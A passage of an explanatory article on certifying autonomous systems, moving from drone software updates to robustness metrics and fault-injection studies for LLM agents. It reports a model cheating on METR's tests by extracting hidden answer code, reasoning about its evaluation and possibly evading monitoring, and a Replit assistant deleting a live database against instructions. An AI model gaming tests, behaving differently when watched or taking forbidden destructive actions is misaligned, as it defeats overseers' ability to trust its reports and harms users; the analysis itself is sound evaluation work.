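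Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft. Their own safety laws cover them, and the Commission must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 15 does apply directly to some other systems, such as AI safety components that help manage road traffic or the electricity supply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in certain regulated products to 2 August 2028.

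### When the software changes

An approval covers one version of a system in one set of conditions, but the system and the conditions both change. The Amazon drones' sensors failed after a software update. Repeating every test after every update would be safe but expensive. If the delivery drone's operator released an update every two weeks, it would have to stage nearly 78,000 outages a year, or about 1,300 hours of flying without satellite navigation.

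Manufacturers would like to avoid seeking new approval for each updated model. In October, the Netherlands presented the idea of an AI management system to a UN working group. Auditors would instead examine how a company collects data, trains its models and controls changes. This would be much faster, but a well-run process can still produce a bad update.

Researchers have proposed dynamic, or lifelong, certification. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) defines it as repeatedly revising which uses are permitted in which contexts. An authority might first let drones deliver parcels over fields in light wind, then allow deliveries between tower blocks once there is enough evidence. It could also withdraw a permission or make it conditional on more human oversight. The paper compares this with how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, though it acknowledges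 that the agency's procedures can't be applied directly to software.

Testing moves through early, transitional and confirmatory stages, and can return to an earlier one. According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), after a change engineers would need to document and test only the changed parameters, and run regression tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything. This is easier to apply to a drone with a new battery than to a retrained neural network, because training can change every parameter at once. Japan raised a related concern in October that investigators may be unable to trace the cause of an error in driving systems that use a single network for everything from perception to decisions.

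The idea is still at the research stage. *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) describes a project at six American universities, led by the University of Texas at Austin, that will explore it for fighting fires on ships and dealing with underwater mines. One aim is to understand how safety guarantees weaken outside the conditions engineers have tested.

Earlier, Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018) that a robot do part of the checking itself, using two models. The safety model records the limits and assumptions from its certification. The self model describes how the robot's parts should behave, and prognostic methods update it as the parts wear. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10, the robot can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned and ignore it or call an operator.

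The robot checks whether it is still within the limits that a regulator approved, much as a runtime monitor does. Despite the name, it doesn't issue its own certificate. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that wrong values sent on time are often harder to catch, though the robot may detect them if its self model describes what the data should look like.

A certificate that keeps changing is harder to audit than a fixed one. After a crash, an investigator has to establish which software the drone was running, which conditions the certificate permitted that day, and which evidence supported them. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) argues that dynamic certification keeps a "decision trail" because modelling and testing continue throughout the system's life. Such a trail would help, as long as the operator can't edit it and the auditor can still run the old version of the software.

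Frequent decisions also make a wrong approval more likely. A test at 95 percent confidence wrongly passes a drone whose failure rate is exactly at the permitted limit one time in 20. If an operator submitted 26 such versions in a year, each with a fresh test, the chance of at least one passing would be 74 percent. The authority could demand stronger evidence for each update or limit the total risk of wrong approvals over a year. Either would bring back much of the testing that lifelong certification was meant to avoid.

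The authority could reduce the burden by treating restrictions and extensions differently. An operator that discovers a problem in strong gusts should be able to stop flying in them immediately and tell the authority afterwards. But it should have to wait for the authority to approve new evidence before flying in stronger gusts than previously allowed, because otherwise it would be certifying its own drone.

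## Can software agents be certified in the same way?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a search engine, a booking database or a payment system. Given a request, the model writes a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Ordinary software, called the scaffold, executes the call and returns the tool's result to the model. The model uses the result to select its next step, and the loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished.

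An airline might let such an agent change bookings and issue refunds without anyone approving each one. Much of the drone's certificate has a counterpart here:

| For the drone | For the software agent |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor reading | A tool's reply |
| Sensor degradation | A timeout, or a truncated or malformed reply |
| Interference | A well-formed reply with misleading content, by accident or on purpose |
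| Emergency landing | Stopping and handing the task back to a person |

A drone on the ground is in a stable state, but a software agent that stops halfway through a task may not be. Suppose it has to move a passenger to a later flight and cancels the old booking first. If the booking tool then fails, stopping leaves the passenger without a seat. The developer can avoid this by making the agent book the new seat before it cancels the old one. Handing tasks back also requires staff to finish them. If one broken database affects every agent, the airline's staff will receive all the unfinished tasks at once, much as Waymo's remote staff did during the San Francisco blackout.

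### Robustness as a ratio

Researchers at Princeton have tried to measure how well such agents cope. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first released in February and since revised, define three robustness scores. Acc₀ is the share of tasks an agent completes under normal conditions, and each score compares it with the share completed under one kind of disruption:

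R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

R_env = min(Acc_pert / Acc₀, 1)

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1)

For the fault score, tools time out or return errors. An agent that completes 80 percent of tasks normally and 72 percent with these faults has a fault score of 0.9. For the environment score, the information stays the same but its format changes, so "14:00" becomes "2:00 PM" and a field called flight_number becomes flightNumber. For the prompt score, another model rewrites the user's request with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried customer.

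Dividing by Acc₀, the success rate without faults, separates robustness from ability. This helps researchers compare agents but can mislead a certifier, because an agent that completes only 20 percent of its tasks both with and without faults gets a perfect score of 1. A certificate would therefore have to state the success rate under faults as well as the ratio.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or pay refunds. The second set was 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The agents attempted each task five times and also attempted five rewordings of it.

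Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench for handling faults and changed formats, and fairly high on GAIA. Rewording the task lowered scores more, especially on GAIA. The researchers' explanation is that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so it usually picks the same one even if it slightly misreads the request. An agent searching the open web may follow a different line of search and compound the mistake at every later step.

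Their overall reliability score combines robustness with consistency, which is whether repeated runs of a task turn out alike, and predictability, which is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. They report safety separately because an average could hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time.

Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Larger models were generally more robust and better calibrated, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores.

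The predictability results matter most for the fallback. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at telling which tasks they will fail. An agent without that ability can't choose the right tasks to hand back. The agents tested also reported their confidence only after they had finished, when an airline agent would already have paid the refund.

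### How many faults reached the agent?

The high fault scores are weaker evidence than they appear. According to the published pseudocode, the test software disrupts 20 percent of tool calls but then retries each disrupted call itself, up to three times, with success rates of 30, 50 and 70 percent. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so a fault reaches the agent on only about 2 percent of its calls.

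If a task takes ten tool calls, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a fault, the share of tasks that meet at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

An agent that failed every affected task would still keep 82 percent of its normal success rate and score 0.82. With 50 calls per task, the share of affected tasks rises to 64 percent. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes the same effect in its own tests, which also inject faults at each step. A fault rate in a certificate therefore means little unless the task length is also given.

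*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) exposed agents to far more faults and got a very different result. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common format for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public projects that provide such tools, had a language model classify the faults people reported, and injected faults in the same proportions. About 71 percent of the faults were explicit error messages, and about 91 percent were permanent, meaning they recur on every call until someone fixes the tool.

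The experiment covered 25 tasks, each run three times with every combination of two open models from OpenAI and three scaffolds, for a total of 450 runs with faults. The agent encountered at least one fault in about 88 percent of them. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But the agents still finished 420 of the 450 runs, so an operator who checked only whether they had finished would have missed most of the damage.

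The larger model has about six times as many parameters as the smaller one but didn't keep a larger share of its normal score. The uncertainty is wide enough that size could still help modestly. The choice of scaffold seemed to matter more, although Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, partly because some scaffolds made more tool calls and so met more faults.

They describe their method as a stress test rather than a way to certify agents. People tend to report faults that persist, and the reports show the relative frequency of each kind of fault, not how often tools fail. To get a failure rate, an airline would have to weight the results by how often each fault appears in its own logs, just as the drone's operator has to weight gusts by how often they occur.

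### Wrong replies that look right

An error message at least tells the agent that something has gone wrong. In the Princeton test, about 90 percent of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or failed connections, and none were complete but wrong answers. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested both kinds. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and ran each task normally and with four faults. The fault was either an error message or a wrong answer in the correct format, and it occurred either once or on every call to that tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest success rate without faults, did as follows:

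| Fault | Tasks completed | With a warning in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77% | – |
| Error message, once | 49% | 75.5% |
| Error message, every time | 27% | 39.5% |
| Wrong answer, once | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Wrong answer, every time | 6% | 25.25% |

The warning told the agent that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover. It almost eliminated the harm from a single error message, which suggests that the model could already recover but often didn't try. An operator can easily add such a warning, but the certificate then has to name the exact prompt, because the success rate depends so much on it.

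The warning helped less with wrong answers. Some were absurd, such as a negative number of items in stock, so a careful agent could have caught them. Calling the tool again will expose a wrong answer that occurs only once, but if it recurs, the agent needs a second source. An agent with only one source can't detect a price that is a week old but looks normal, for the same reason that the drone couldn't detect a constant 30 m error in its only position sensor.

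A quarter of the tasks had no alternative tool. When a tool failed permanently in one of these tasks, Zhu and colleagues counted stopping as success. That seems right for a certificate, since an agent whose fallback is to stop would otherwise get no credit for using it.

They also compared six open models of different sizes. For every tenfold increase in size, the share of tasks completed without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points, but the share of faults the agent recovered from rose by only 4.88 points. Six models from four developers are a small sample, and they differ in more than size. Still, the result agrees with the Princeton finding that capability improves faster than reliability.

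*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool for studying one failure at a time. The tool records the replies an agent receives in a normal run, then runs the agent again with a reply altered by one of 12 kinds of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, meaning the agent confidently used a wrong reply. A developer can change the agent and replay the same fault to see whether the change worked. This is useful for debugging, but passing the replay shows only that the agent can handle that fault in that task.

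### Eight runs in a row

Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time. If its runs are independent, the chance that eight in a row all succeed is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43 percent

An airline agent that scores 90 percent would still fail many times a day if it handled hundreds of daily requests.

Two agents can also reach 90 percent in different ways. One might succeed 90 percent of the time on every task. Another might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. Over eight attempts at each task, the first agent would succeed every time on 43 percent of the tasks and the second on 90 percent. The second is much easier to certify, because its operator can find the tasks it fails and exclude them.

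Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with outcome consistency. If p is the agent's success rate on one task, they calculate (2p − 1)² and average it over all tasks. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores zero. (With only five runs per task, random variation inflates the score, so even this coin-flipping agent would average 0.2.)

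Outcome consistency was low across the models, ranging from 30 to 75 percent according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's summary of the February version. The team has since corrected a mistake in the preprint's calculation, so these figures are only a rough guide. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in word choice where the models allowed it, but runs still differed because of small rounding differences and changes in the load on the supplier's computers. An auditor who repeats a test can't expect the same result, and has to compare success rates over many runs.

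*ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs, rewordings and tool faults in one grid, which could reveal failures that appear only when a rewording and a fault coincide. But its main experiment ran each combination twice. An agent with a 90 percent success rate passes both runs 81 percent of the time, and one with a 70 percent rate passes both 49 percent of the time, so two runs of a task can't distinguish them reliably.

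### What counts as a success

Inspectors can measure how far a drone is from its centre line, but it is often harder to tell whether a software agent has succeeded. In June 2026, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

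The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
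| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these three figures a robust measurement. The model and its attempts were the same in every row, yet the estimate changed by a factor of more than 20. A certificate based on such a test must therefore include the scoring rule, and the authority should set that rule before anyone sees the results.

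The cautious way to score cheating on a test depends on the claim being certified. If the claim is that an agent will do its job, cheating should count as failure, because an agent that cheats on a test may also cheat at its work. If the claim is that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, counting cheating as failure could make the model look less capable than it is.

Other tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. One of Iannillo and colleagues' agents converted units from memory without using the conversion tool. The automatic judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. If such answers get no credit, the measured drop in task fulfilment under faults rises from 58 to 63 percent. The answer key can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

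### What the drone has and the agent lacks

The drone's proof works because physics limits how far an accelerometer error can carry the aircraft in a minute, but no equation limits how far an agent's next action can depart from what its user intended. Rabanser and colleagues report that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A verifier can still prove properties of the software around the model, but those proofs don't show that the model will choose a sensible action.

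The range of possible actions is also open, because an agent that can write code or browse the web can do things that nobody listed beforehand. Engineers can narrow this range by limiting the agent's tools, much as a safety filter limits a drone's commands. If the payment software rejects every refund above $500, the limit holds whatever the model writes, and engineers can verify it in a few lines of code. But the limit wouldn't stop an $80 refund to the wrong customer.

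Rabanser and colleagues explain that classical reliability engineering requires a definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and stated operating conditions. They consider all three ill-defined for agents built on language models. An agent may reach the right result unsafely, and it may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody anticipated. They therefore present their scores as a working way to compare agents, and say that formal definitions are still needed.

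Unlike the drone's operator, who decides when to install an update, an agent's operator often rents the model over the internet, and the supplier may change or withdraw it. A certificate would need to name a fixed version of the model and require the supplier to announce changes. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes that auditors issue certificates that software continually checks against the agent's operating data. Unusual behaviour would trigger a new assessment, and a safety incident could lead to emergency revocation. But by the paper's own account this process has no formal protocol yet, and the proposal does not specify how an agent should behave while its certificate is suspended. In the airline's case, staff would have to take over the agent's work at short notice.

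The sampling arithmetic for the drone assumes that a system behaves in the test as it will in use. An agent may be able to recognise a test and behave differently in it. If so, even thousands of clean runs wouldn't put an upper bound on its failure rate in use, because they would sample different behaviour. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. METR also warns that future models might learn to evade monitoring rather than to behave well. It says that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary tests before deployment don't provide.

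### One use or every use

An authority could certify an agent for a single use, such as changing airline bookings, or for whatever its users ask. The narrow certificate has clear advantages because the airline can list the agent's tools, define failures such as a wrong refund or an unconfirmed cancellation, and estimate from its records how often each kind of request occurs. Reliability has also improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA, possibly because τ-bench is more structured, although Rabanser and colleagues note that other differences between the benchmarks may explain this.

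Results also vary between tasks. In Iannillo and colleagues' tests, faults lowered the score by 19 percent on a unit conversion task and by 97 percent on one that needed live data about computer games. A general certificate based on the average drop would misstate robustness on both tasks.

The argument for a general certificate is mainly practical. Developers sell general agents, and certifying thousands of uses separately would be slow and expensive. Some weaknesses, such as trusting a wrong reply, probably affect every product built on the same model, so it makes sense to look for them once. People will also give a general agent tasks outside any certified list, where a narrow certificate doesn't protect them.

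General tests seem useful for finding such shared weaknesses, but only a narrow claim can meet the standard set for the drone, because the conditions a failure rate covers can be specified only for a narrow claim. Even for an airline agent, it is hard to monitor whether conversations stay within those conditions, since customers can type anything. A request to change a flight can turn into a question about the customer's legal rights, and no sensor detects when that happens.

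The required success rate also depends on supervision. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, yet unacceptable when it works alone.

### Certificates already on sale

Companies can already buy certification for software agents. The best-known scheme made specifically for them is AIUC-1, which arc42's *AIUC-1* describes as the commercial initiative of a single small company, AIUC. The scheme's six principles include reliability, which covers consistent behaviour, error handling and recovery. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards body BSI, says the scheme combines a structured audit with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. BSI carries out the part of the audit that covers an organisation's policies, processes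 and controls.

According to Sensiba, an audit firm that works with the scheme, the process begins with defining the product or agent to assess and reviewing its architecture. The certificate therefore applies to a particular agent, not to every agent built on the same model. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, announced that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 trustmark in its public registry of cloud providers.

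AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Critics see a conflict of interest, because a company that earns money from certificates has a reason to grant them. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since the company loses money when a certified agent causes damage. This incentive is real but weaker for harms that the policy excludes or that fall on people who never make a claim.

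Organisations can also be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that this certificate is evidence about how an organisation governs its AI, whereas an assurance engagement on a particular system would examine whether that system stays within its mandate.

METR's tests are more technical, but METR doesn't issue certificates, and it needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the teams' review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

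A buyer should check which version of the model, which tools and which data the auditors examined. To judge robustness, the buyer also needs to know which faults the testers injected, how many reached the agent, how often it acted on a wrong reply, and how the testers scored a run in which it stopped and asked for help.
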